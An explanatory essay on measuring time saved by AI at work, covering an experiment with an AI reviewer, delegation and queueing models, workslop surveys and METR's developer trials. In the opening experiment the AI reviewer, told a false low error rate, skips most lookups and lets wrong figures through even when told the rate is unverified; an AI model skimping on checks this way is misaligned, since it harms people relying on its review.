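BCG's consultants may have accepted GPT-4's wrong answer because they trusted the model or because they had little at stake. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling people different error rates while keeping the stakes the same. Lijo ran a similar experiment in October 2026, with an AI model as the reviewer. Companies already use AI models to check each other's work, and everything the models look up is easy to record.

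The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from Anthropic. It received briefs with nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings and could look up the true figures one at a time. In its prompt, a lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, which saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error (27 ÷ 600 minutes).

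Lijo planted errors in 30% of 40 briefs. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer looked something up in every brief, and no wrong figure got through. When the prompt gave a rate of 3% for the same briefs, the reviewer made an average of seven fewer lookups and checked nothing in 29 of the 40. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs (95% confidence interval 10% to 35%).

Using the time values in the prompt, the false error rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. The reviewer was still as good at recognising mistakes, and it corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed a wrong one. Errors escaped because it didn't look up the lines that would have exposed them. Its arithmetic was sound. If 3% of briefs really had contained an error, leaving them unchecked would have lost 18 minutes per brief on average,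 less than the 27 minutes for a full check.

In a third version, the prompt again gave a rate of 3% but told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 briefs, the reviewer noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing. Wrong figures got through in 17.5% of briefs, which is too close to 22.5% to say the instruction made a difference.

The reviewer also didn't adjust its checking gradually, even though it should have under Lijo's formula. In a separate test with truthful error rates, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. At an error rate of 2% it usually checked nothing, at 5% it checked everything about half the time, and from 10% upwards it always checked everything. The reviewer ignored the value of a partial check, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

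The experiment tested only one reviewer model, and the prompt told it exactly what checking and errors would cost. An employee usually has to guess both. The errors were also planted, and may have been easier or harder to find than natural ones. Lijo had planned to compare the two, but the model that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own. The sample was only large enough to detect big effects. So the experiment is good evidence that a false error rate can make this reviewer careless, but weak evidence of how far people would react the same way.

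### Workers who gain by not checking

People seem to weigh the effort of checking against the stakes, according to a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues that Lijo cites. But the worker's stakes can be much smaller than the employer's. If a missed error takes up 600 minutes in total and the worker has to deal with only 60 of them, Lijo's formula gives that worker a threshold of 10% (5 ÷ 50) instead of 0.85%. A worker who knows that the model makes errors in 9% of drafts would then gain by not checking any of them.

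*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict mathematically. A worker can do a task by hand, or let AI do it and either check the result or not. The worker chooses the option that is best for themselves, given their gain from success, their loss from failure and the effort each option takes. The employer usually gains more from success and loses more from failure, but can't dictate how the worker does the task.

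In this model, a better AI can make the work worse. A worker who is bad at spotting AI errors might succeed 75% of the time by hand. In the researchers' main example, success is worth 14 points more to the worker than failure, and doing the task by hand might take 1 point of effort. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, handing it the task lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, an average loss of 1.4 points. That is more than the effort saved, so the worker keeps doing the task by hand.

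Now suppose the AI improves to 70% accuracy. The worker now loses only 0.7 points by handing over the task, so that becomes the worker's better choice. The AI's improvement therefore lowers the accuracy of the work the employer gets from 75% to 70%, even though the worker hasn't misjudged anything. If workers also overestimate the AI, the problem gets worse, because more of them hand over tasks they should have done or checked themselves.

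Workers who check well, by contrast, can hand slow tasks to the AI, catch most of its errors and produce better work than they would alone. Huang and colleagues therefore expect AI to widen the gap between good and bad checkers, even if both used to do the work equally well by hand. They also find that small differences in skill can lead to sudden changes in behaviour, because a worker who is only slightly better off delegating will delegate everything.

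In Huang and colleagues' model, more workers check AI output when their employer can observe checking and rewards it. Paying more for correct work can also help, but the effect of the same bonus varies between workers. Neither approach does much for people who have no time to check, such as overloaded reviewers. When the model includes a time limit, workers delegate more or check less.

Huang and colleagues used one clinician's readings of 38 patient cases to show how real data could fit their model. The clinician read the cases with and without AI, at least two weeks apart, and a reading counted as correct only if it matched expert diagnoses on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone got 17 right, and the AI alone got 14. With AI, the clinician got 15 right and took 32% less time.

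Huang and colleagues' formulas imply that the clinician spent over 90% of the assisted time checking but caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. If so, a record of review time could look reassuring even when the review catches few errors. But these numbers come from the formulas' assumptions, since nobody watched the clinician work. A difference of two cases could also easily be due to chance, and the researchers present the example as an illustration, not a test.

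### How many clean drafts it takes to stop checking

Checking every draft indefinitely isn't sensible either. GPT-5's results on GDPval suggest that about 18% of its drafts were bad or catastrophic (29% of the 61% that lost). If review caught all of these and the expert then redid them, a 109-minute review would be worth the time only if the average bad draft would otherwise do harm equivalent to more than about 17 hours of work. Bad drafts of routine internal documents might do less harm than that. But about 3% of the ratings for losing drafts were "catastrophic", a category that included wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud, and preventing a few such errors could easily justify reviewing every draft.

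Where errors are expensive, a firm needs evidence that the model's error rate is below the threshold. Test scores aren't enough, because they come from other tasks. Lijo proposes auditing drafts of the kind the firm actually uses and counting how many in a row contain no errors. If the true error rate were *q*, the chance that *k* drafts would all be error-free is (1 − *q*)^*k*. Once that chance falls below 5%, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is lower than *q*. Reaching that point takes about 3 ÷ *q* error-free drafts in a row.

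At the 0.85% threshold, the firm would need 352 audited drafts with no errors. At the 4.5% threshold from the AI-reviewer experiment, it would need about 67. If the auditors find one error, that draft still counts, and the firm would need a sample of about 560 drafts with no other errors to reach the same confidence for the 0.85% threshold.

A firm that already checks every draft can collect much of this evidence by recording what it finds. The audits have to be thorough, because an auditor who misses errors will make the model look safer than it is. The sample must also match the work, since 352 clean reports based on spreadsheets are no reason to stop checking reports based on interviews. The firm also needs a new count for each new version of the model.

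Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 error-free briefs for Lijo, twice as many as needed to justify skipping review at the 4.5% threshold. Sonnet reviewed 20 of the drafts with no information about their error rate, checked every figure, and found nothing to correct. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. The review was a waste at those stakes, but at a threshold of 0.85%, Haiku would have needed another 212 error-free briefs to justify skipping it.

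## Mistakes that come back as work for someone else

Few firms will audit hundreds of drafts before they start using a model, so some mistakes will get through. Take the analyst who spent six minutes on the brief about three companies and handed it over with two wrong figures. A manager copies one of them into a slide, and the next week a client notices that it doesn't match the published accounts. The manager apologises, corrects the slide and asks a third colleague to go back through the filings for other errors.

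All of this is rework, meaning anyone's later work caused by an error missed before handover. The analyst's time was recorded only up to handover, so the measured saving is still 84 minutes. If the firm counts finished tasks, it may even count the colleague's correction as an extra one.

Errors usually take longer to fix the later someone finds them, because more people have used them by then. If the manager had looked up the figure before making the slide, fixing it would have taken a few minutes. Sometimes people outside the firm find the error. eWeek's *AI Tools Flood Workplaces With ‘Workslop,’ Hurting Productivity and Team Trust* (2025) describes a report by the consulting firm Deloitte Australia that misquoted a judge and cited works that don't exist. If nobody finds the error, nobody spends time on rework, but a decision is still based on a wrong number.

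Rework also delays people who had nothing to do with the mistake, because their requests have to wait while the colleague goes through the filings.

### How a few long repairs make everyone wait

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, study this delay with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Their model is a team that handles tasks one at a time. A task's service time is all the time the team spends on it, including review and any rework. The arrival rate is how many tasks come in per hour, and capacity is how many hours of attention the team can supply per hour. If work comes in at least as fast as the team can do it, the queue keeps growing. Even a team with time to spare will sometimes have a queue, because tasks arrive at random and can bunch together.

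How long tasks wait depends on how much service times vary as well as on their average. Suppose one team takes exactly 60 minutes over every task, while another alternates between 10 and 110 minutes, which also averages 60. A task that arrives while the first team is busy will wait an average of 30 minutes for the current job to finish. The second team spends 11 of every 12 working hours on long jobs, so a task that arrives while it is busy will usually arrive during one of those, and will wait an average of about 51 minutes for the current job to finish.

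The formula for the average wait dates from the 1930s:

**W = λq ÷ [2C(C − λm)]**

Here *W* is the average time a task waits before the team starts on it, *λ* is the arrival rate, *C* is the capacity and *m* is the average service time. The spread of task times affects the wait through *q*, the average of the squared service times. Squaring gives long tasks extra weight, since one three-hour task adds 9 to the total while three one-hour tasks add only 3. The wait grows without limit as the team's spare capacity, *C* − *λm*, shrinks towards zero.

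In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, doing a task by hand takes 60 minutes on average, and the time doesn't vary much. With AI, the team spends 30 minutes reviewing each draft, and 85% of tasks end there. The other 15% contain an error that the review missed and need more work later. The average with AI is 51 minutes per task, which implies that each repair takes about 140 minutes (30 + 0.15 × 140 = 51).

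A stopwatch that stops at handover would show a time saving of 50%. Including rework, the saving is 15%, which is still a gain. The break-even error cost is 200 minutes (30 ÷ 0.15), and repairs take only 140, so AI looks worthwhile by that test too. But if 0.6 tasks arrive per hour and the team has a capacity of 1, tasks wait longer:

| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average service time (*m*) | 60 min | 51 min |
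| Average squared service time (*q*, in hours squared) | 1.10 | 1.63 |
| Share of the time the team is busy | 60% | 51% |
| **Average wait before the team starts** | **49.5 min** | **59.7 min** |
| Wait plus service time | 109.5 min | 110.7 min |

The team has less work to do, yet the average task waits 10 minutes longer before anyone starts it. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the variance wedge. The occasional long repair delays every task queued behind it, and at this arrival rate these delays outweigh the time saved on the other tasks.

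In this example, though, the average time from a task's arrival to its completion barely changes, because the shorter service time almost makes up for the longer wait. According to the formula, AI lengthens that average only when between about 0.48 and 0.67 tasks arrive per hour, and never by much more than a minute. The change is larger for individual tasks. Those without an escaped error take about 90 minutes in total, 20 fewer than by hand, while those that need repair take nearly four hours.

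AI also shortens the wait itself once more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. At 0.9 tasks per hour, the average wait is almost five hours by hand and just over three with AI. A team that busy has very little spare capacity, so saving nine minutes per task outweighs the delays from long repairs.

The result also depends on the error rate. If errors escaped in 12% of tasks instead of 15%, and review and repairs took as long as before, AI would shorten the wait even at 0.6 tasks per hour. If they escaped in only 5%, the average wait would drop to about 20 minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo chose their numbers to illustrate the effect, not from a real team's data, so the example shows that faster work can mean longer waits, not that it usually does.

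### Why busy reviewers check less

A real reviewer wouldn't spend 30 minutes on every draft. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore also consider a reviewer who glances at each draft, judges how likely it is to contain an error, and then decides how long to check it. A vague citation or a missing calculation might make a draft look risky. As with one worker checking their own drafts, there is a level of risk below which checking isn't worth the time:

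**risk below which a draft goes unchecked = θ ÷ (κK)**

*K* is the loss if an error escapes, and *κ* is how fast the reviewer finds errors. If *κ* is 2 per hour, finding an error takes half an hour on average. The new term, *θ*, is the loss from using an hour of the reviewer's time. As the queue grows, each hour of review delays more tasks, so *θ* rises and more drafts go unchecked.

In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, 0.75 tasks arrive per hour, and a change in the mix of tasks makes risky drafts more common. The extra review and rework make the team busier, and the threshold for checking a draft rises from 11% to 33%. A draft with a 30% chance of containing an error would have received about 31 minutes of checking before the change and gets none after it. For a draft with a 60% chance, checking falls from 52 minutes to 18. The reviewer knows exactly how risky each draft is and checks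 less because the team is busier, not out of laziness or too much trust in the model. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that busy periods, such as the end of a financial quarter, often bring more difficult cases too, so checking may drop when it would catch the most errors.

This prediction assumes that a missed error does the same harm however busy the team is. But if the error comes back to the same team, fixing it also takes time when time is scarce, which is a reason to check more carefully. If such repairs were the only harm, this would cancel out the reason to check less, and a longer queue wouldn't change the threshold. Busy reviewers therefore have the most reason to cut back on checking when the harm falls on someone else, such as a customer or another department.

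### When AI relieves an overloaded team

Suppose 1.1 tasks arrive per hour and each takes an hour by hand. The team gets 66 minutes of work every hour, so its backlog keeps growing. AI can stop this only if review plus average rework takes less time than doing the task by hand. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, review and rework take 51 minutes per task, compared with 60 by hand.

The team also has to use AI on at least 61% of its tasks, because it needs to save 6 minutes of work per hour and using AI on every task would save about 10 (1.1 × 9). If more than about 1.18 tasks arrive per hour, the backlog will grow even if the team uses AI on all of them.

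AI saves 9 minutes per task, but a manager who looks only at time up to handover will see a saving of 30. Using AI on 18% of tasks will then seem enough to stop the backlog growing, when it would still grow by about four minutes of work every hour.

The mistake is harder to notice if a different team does the repairs. At 0.6 tasks per hour, if the first team only reviewed drafts and never saw the errors again, its average wait would fall from 50 minutes to about 6. Its manager could truthfully report a large improvement while another team received nearly 13 minutes of extra work every hour. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI will look artificially cheap whenever its errors end up with customers, auditors or other departments that the firm's figures leave out.

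The model greatly simplifies real workplaces. It treats the team as a single pool of attention, when AI might reduce drafting by junior staff while giving senior staff more to review. It treats a repair as the last part of the original task, but an error may surface weeks later and interrupt other work. It also treats all tasks as equally suitable for AI, so the team gets the shortest waits by using AI for everything or for nothing. A real team could use it for routine cases and do the difficult ones by hand. Finally, the number of new tasks in the model doesn't depend on the wait, whereas real customers may give up or contact the firm again.

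Real work also tends to arrive in bursts, such as before deadlines. Bartolucci and Vivo expect this to make the variance wedge worse, but their approximation for bursty arrivals suggests the opposite in their own example. If the gaps between tasks had twice the variance, the average wait at 0.6 tasks per hour would be about 95 minutes by hand and 86 with AI. Bursts create queues even when every task takes the same time, and a team with less work per task clears those queues sooner.

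None of this is unique to AI. Outsourcing a job or giving it to a junior colleague can also make the typical task quicker and the occasional repair much longer. Most of the data so far on how much rework AI causes in practice come from surveys.

### What office workers report about poor AI output

The best-known survey is about "workslop", which *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) defines as AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't help the recipient get the job done. BetterUp, which sells leadership coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. About 40% said they had received workslop in the past month.

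According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, recipients spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes dealing with each case of workslop, about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have taken to do the work without AI. If that is right, the sender's use of AI not only moved work to a colleague but also increased the total time spent on it. But these figures are people's own estimates, and a recipient can only guess how long the sender would have taken.

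BetterUp also puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, and at more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 41% or so of employees who received workslop, which works out to about $76 per employee across the whole company. The researchers calculated the cost from the salaries and times that respondents reported, according to The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside*.

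The research paper *Workslop* gives slightly lower figures, based on a representative survey of 962 American desk workers. Of these, 38% had received workslop, and they spent around 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. By comparison, AI users in the St. Louis Fed's survey reported saving 2.2 hours a week, or more than nine hours a month. The two surveys covered different people, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the net time saved. Still, the figures don't suggest that workslop cancels out the time AI saves.

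The estimates also don't fit together very well. At nearly two hours per case, 3.4 hours a month is about two cases. BetterUp's respondents thought 15% of the work they received was workslop. If two cases were 15% of that work, colleagues would have sent them only about a dozen pieces of work a month. Perhaps people remembered the worst cases when they estimated the time and counted every padded email when they estimated the share.

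A bigger problem is that recipients had to decide for themselves what was workslop, so they may have blamed AI for bad reports that colleagues wrote unaided. People also sent each other bad reports long before ChatGPT, so a survey without a comparison from before AI, or from offices that don't use it, can't show how much of the wasted time is new.

The senders' answers are more convincing on this point, because people usually know whether they used AI and have little reason to confess to something they didn't do. In the *Workslop* sample, 52.7% admitted to sending at least some workslop. This was more common among people who trusted AI a lot and those whose employers encouraged them to use it. In *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) report that the main reason senders gave was being stretched too thin, which fits the prediction that busy people check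 less. They blame management, and recommend clearer rules for using AI and more trust within teams. Those may be good ideas, but Robichaux is the chief executive and Niederhoffer the chief scientist of BetterUp, which sells services to help managers with such problems.

Workday (2026), which sells software for managing staff and finances, reports a larger loss. It commissioned a November 2025 survey by Hanover Research of 3,200 full-time employees who used AI and worked for companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Of these, 85% said AI saved them one to seven hours a week, and Workday concludes that nearly 40% of the time saved is spent on rework.

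But Workday uses "rework" more broadly than this. It includes verifying and rewriting AI output, which people often do before they hand anything over. Timing the task would already capture that work, so the 40% doesn't measure how much work missed errors create for other people. Workday also counts it as a burden that 77% of daily users review AI-generated work at least as carefully as work by humans, though that review may be what keeps errors from reaching others. In its press release, Workday blames "generic" AI tools for the losses and promotes its own AI products as the alternative. Even if the 40% figure is right, employees keep about 60% of the time they save.

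Independent evidence is harder to find, but a newer study comes from a company with a commercial interest in the opposite result. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,534 employees of Microsoft, which sells AI tools for offices. Most of the researchers also work there, and the others are from two American universities. In written answers, 187 respondents (18.9%) said that AI moved work onto the people who received its output.

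These employees described the problem in their own words instead of ticking a box, so others may have experienced it without mentioning it. But the figure doesn't measure how often the problem happens or how many hours it takes, and one technology company isn't typical of all offices. Choudhuri and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged colleagues who disclosed using AI to be less competent. That gives senders a reason not to disclose it, and recipients who don't know that a model wrote a document can't tell that it may need extra checking.

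*Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Tobi Lütke, who runs the online shopping company Shopify, complained that unreviewed AI output was being passed to colleagues. The article also cites data from a freelance marketplace that show rising demand for people to clean up AI output. Firms that hire someone to fix AI work clearly have a real problem, but demand would also rise if firms were simply using more AI with the same share of errors.

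None of these surveys timed the repairs or traced them back to the tasks that caused them. Bartolucci and Vivo recommend that firms do both, by recording how long people spend on each task, including reviews, and linking every correction to the original work. Firms would need to keep these records long enough to catch the rare tasks that take a long time to repair. In the example with 51-minute tasks, 15% of tasks need repair, but those repairs take up 41% of the team's working time. A firm that stopped recording after a week could miss most of these repairs.

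## Timing software developers with and without AI

Time-saved figures leave out missed errors and later repairs, and they can also be wrong, as two METR trials with software developers show. In the first, developers believed AI had saved them about a fifth of their time, but they took about a fifth longer with it. In the second, so many developers avoided working without AI that METR doesn't trust the result.

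### Sixteen developers who thought they were faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers had worked on their own projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed issues in the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, the researchers used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each issue.

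The developers finished 246 issues in the first half of 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Issues took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, along with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models at the time.

Issues took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Hardly anyone expected this:

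| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before starting | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| **Measured** | **+19%** |

The outside experts had a detailed description of the trial, and the researchers offered to pay them for accurate forecasts. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports a gap of 43 percentage points between the developers' forecast and the result. For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it and needed 119.

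The developers' estimate afterwards was almost as far off, even though they had by then spent many hours with the tools. One reason may be that nobody did the same issue twice, so they could only imagine how long each issue would have taken the other way. Although they misjudged AI's overall effect, they predicted fairly well which issues would be long and which short, and they had some idea of where AI was useful. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on the third of issues where the developers expected the largest savings.

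The developers may also have mistaken ease for speed. One said working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. Easier work is a real benefit that time measurements leave out, but the ease doesn't make the work faster.

The trial measured time better than most studies do. Developers logged the active time they spent on each issue, so unlike people who report time saved, they didn't have to imagine how long the work would have taken another way. The researchers checked these logs against screen recordings. On the issues with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on the logs and 25% based on the length of the recordings.

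Another contributor usually reviewed the code after the developer submitted it, and the measured time also included any changes the reviewer requested. These changes took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, though the difference could be due to chance. Because the projects had strict standards, the code had to reach roughly the same quality with or without AI before the developer could stop. The measurement did not include the reviewer's time or any bugs that people found later.

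### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in the screen recordings, to within about ten seconds. After they removed recordings with technical problems, rule-breaking or times that didn't match the logs, they had 84 hours of work on 74 issues. Developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on screen. Waiting took up about 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up the output took about 9%.

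Much of this effort was wasted. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and often tested or edited a suggestion before rejecting it. One spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve an issue, then deleted everything and wrote the code by hand. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. They checked the AI's work a lot but misjudged how long the whole process took, which is a different problem from over-trust, where people check too little.

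AI had less room to help developers who knew the code well. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of issues that developers had done many times before. They also complained that the model lacked information they had never written down, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay to support older versions. The tools did better on unfamiliar work. One developer, using a feature called Git hooks for the first time, thought that AI had saved three hours. But the researchers warn that their comparisons between types of issues rest on small samples and only suggest causes.

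The researchers also considered whether the trial's design caused the slowdown. Developers earned $150 an hour, so they had little reason to hurry. But the rate was the same with and without AI, so hourly pay would explain the result only if AI made developers dawdle more. Paying by the issue would have tempted them to split up issues or cut corners.

Developers may also have been slower with AI because they used it to do more than the issue required. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work with AI, although this could be chance, and longer code isn't necessarily more useful. But developers who said their issues had grown were slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

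Lack of practice is harder to rule out. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, and the group showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with it. The one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI. But that is only one person, and as Becker and colleagues point out, someone who has relied on AI for a long time may also have become slower without it.

One of the 16 developers objected publicly to how people were reading the result. This developer hadn't submitted issues that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Large, open-ended projects, where AI might have helped most, were also hard to turn into neat issues. The models had improved so much since February that the developer thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

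The coin toss still split the submitted issues fairly, so AI probably did slow developers down on those. But the trial can't show how AI affected work that nobody submitted. The developer accepted this, and said the result had made them less confident in their own sense of being faster.

Earlier trials with simpler tasks found large savings. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* contrasts METR's result with a trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which hired programmers built a basic web server 56% faster with the tool. Everyone in that trial had the same small, self-contained task, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. Both results can be right, because starting a small, standard program is very different from working on a huge project that the programmer has maintained for five years.

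### One set of times, several headlines

The figure of 19% also depends on how you average the times. Becker and colleagues worked with the logarithm of each time, which turns percentage changes into equal steps. They fitted this equation to the 246 issues:

**log(time) = *α* + *β* × AI + *δ* × log(forecast time without AI)**

*AI* is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. Some issues take longer than others, and including the forecast removes much of that noise. The effect of AI is *e*^*β* − 1. In this trial *β* was about 0.17, which gives 19%.

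This method compares geometric means, so its result can differ from the change in total hours. For example, two bugs might each take 60 minutes to fix without AI, while with AI one takes 30 minutes and the other takes 120. The halving and doubling cancel out in the geometric mean, which stays at 60 minutes, but the total time rises 25%, from 120 minutes to 150.

Lijo reanalysed METR's public data both ways, with and without the adjustment for forecasts:

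| Extra time with AI | Adjusted for forecasts | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Typical issue (geometric mean) | 19% | 23% |
| Total hours | 24% | 34% |

As in the example with two bugs, total time rises by a larger percentage than the time for a typical issue, because times with AI were more spread out and a few very long jobs add a lot of hours. Lijo estimates that this extra spread alone would turn a 19% increase into one of about 23%.

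The 34% figure is partly due to chance, because the issues in the AI group happened to be a little harder. Developers had forecast that those issues would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the other group. The 19% and 24% figures adjust for this 9% difference, so they are more trustworthy. Which of the two is more useful depends on the reader. A firm budgeting for staff needs the figure for total hours, while a developer about to start an issue is better served by the figure for the typical issue. METR's paper used the 19% as its headline but also reported the 34%.

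In other data, one average could show a slowdown and the other a speedup. Lijo constructs a case in which a tool slows down short tasks and speeds up long ones, making the typical task about 10% slower but cutting total hours by about 10%. A company could truthfully report either result, depending on which average it used.

The uncertainty also depends on the method. The 246 issues came from only 16 developers, so they hold less information than 246 unrelated issues would. Lijo recalculated the interval with a method designed for small groups and got a range from just below zero to 42%, which narrowly includes the possibility of no effect. METR estimated that AI slowed down 75% of the developers. AI probably did slow this group down, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

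We can learn even less from them about how often AI helped. Lijo calculates that AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues. The range is so wide because developers did each issue only once, either with AI or without it.

Suppose three issues took 50, 70 and 90 minutes with AI, and three similar issues took 40, 60 and 80 minutes by hand. The average is 10 minutes longer with AI. Because a coin toss decided which issues were which, we can assume that the first three would also have taken about 40, 60 and 80 minutes by hand, but we don't know which would have taken how long. There are at least two possibilities:

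| Time with AI | By hand, if AI always hurt | By hand, if AI usually helped |
|---|---|---|
| 50 min | 40 min | 60 min |
| 70 min | 60 min | 80 min |
| 90 min | 80 min | 40 min |

In one case, AI added 10 minutes to every issue. In the other, it saved 10 minutes on each of two issues and added 50 to the third. The times we can observe are identical, so we can't tell the cases apart by analyzing them. A company should stop using the tool in the first case, but in the second it should keep the tool and learn when to give up on it.

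### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues described it the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). They kept the basic method but recruited a larger and more varied group of 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Many now used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work on a task for a long time without supervision.

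The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Lijo calculates that the returning developers' total hours fell by 25%, so the choice of average affects the estimate here too.

Both intervals include zero, but trials like these need a lot of data to detect moderate effects. Lijo calculates that a trial as noisy as METR's first would need about 1,350 issues, and many more developers, to have a good chance of detecting a 10% change.

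The main problem, which more data wouldn't fix, is that METR lost the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Those who took part could choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they held some back to avoid the risk of doing them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that took two hours with AI but would take 20 by hand, because doing them without AI would be so painful.

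Suppose that developer has one such job and nine others that take two hours each with or without AI. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the nine, even a perfectly run trial will find that AI saves nothing. Averaging the logarithms of the times for all ten jobs would give a saving of 21%, because the one large saving would get only a tenth of the weight.

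The coin toss can't correct for this, because the selection happens before it. Some developers also dropped tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI on them, and one didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If developers tend to give up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it thinks probably contributed to developers' reluctance to work without AI. METR thinks the main reason was developers' rising expectations of AI.

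Developers in the first trial were very wrong about AI's average effect, but the forecasts in both trials contained some information about which tasks it would speed up most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the second trial, estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, 5% on the other tasks, and 6% across the whole sample. So the missing tasks probably did have larger savings, though perhaps not as large as the developers thought.

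TFD also tried to estimate how much the missing work could matter. The developer who seemed to benefit most saved about 25%. If half of the developers and tasks were missing, and they resembled those with the largest savings in the data, the overall saving would be around 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour large savings and doesn't present the result as a best guess. The true saving could still be higher, because the tasks that people refuse to do without AI may be unlike any they submitted.

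### Timing someone who runs several agents

Coding agents also make it unclear what to time. In the second trial, some developers started an agent on one task and did something unrelated until it finished. They then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

Suppose a developer has three tasks that would each take an hour by hand. With AI, each task needs 5 minutes of instructions, 50 minutes of work by an agent and 15 minutes of review. The developer instructs three agents one after another, waits for the first to finish, then reviews the results in turn. The last review ends 100 minutes after the start.

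| What the clock measures | Total for three tasks | Compared with 180 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Time from start to finish of each task, added up | 240 min | 33% more |
| Time until all three are done | 100 min | 44% less |
| Time the developer spends on the tasks | 60 min | 67% less |

The first clock is wrong because it counts the same minutes several times. Choosing between the other two is harder, and depends on what the developer does during the 40 minutes between giving the last instructions and starting the first review. The saving is close to 67% if they do other useful work in that time, and closer to 44% if they can't concentrate on anything else.

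METR counted only active time in the first trial, and the 67% is based on that count. The participant who criticised how people read the trial admitted to often looking at social media while a prompt ran and staying there well after it had finished, though less so during the trial. A log of active time would leave those minutes out, even though the employer pays for them. Switching between tasks can also make people slower at both, which a timesheet for either task alone won't show.

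METR judged the timing problem less serious than the people and tasks missing from the trial. Some developers also told METR that their code differed depending on whether they used AI, for example in how many automated tests it had. In those cases the trial compared the time taken to make two different products. Others had started choosing different kinds of work because of what agents do well, which makes time saved a poor measure of value even if the timing is accurate.

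The developers' own estimates of the time AI saved them were far too optimistic in the early 2025 trial, while the savings measured in the second trial are probably too low. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

The 40-point error in 2025 shows that people can use a tool for weeks and still be wrong about whether it saves them time. But the error came from one group using particular tools on code they knew extremely well, so it would be a mistake to correct a developer's 2026 estimate by subtracting 40 points. Knowing about the error may make people more cautious. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, its own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier result in mind.

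### Trials that don't require anyone to give up AI

The obvious fixes to the trial all have drawbacks. METR considered assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, so that nobody could choose tasks based on the coin toss. But that would put off even more people who like AI, and comparing different developers requires a larger sample. Short, intensive trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules, but would cost more per developer. Giving everyone the same task would stop them from choosing convenient ones, but the task may not resemble their real work.

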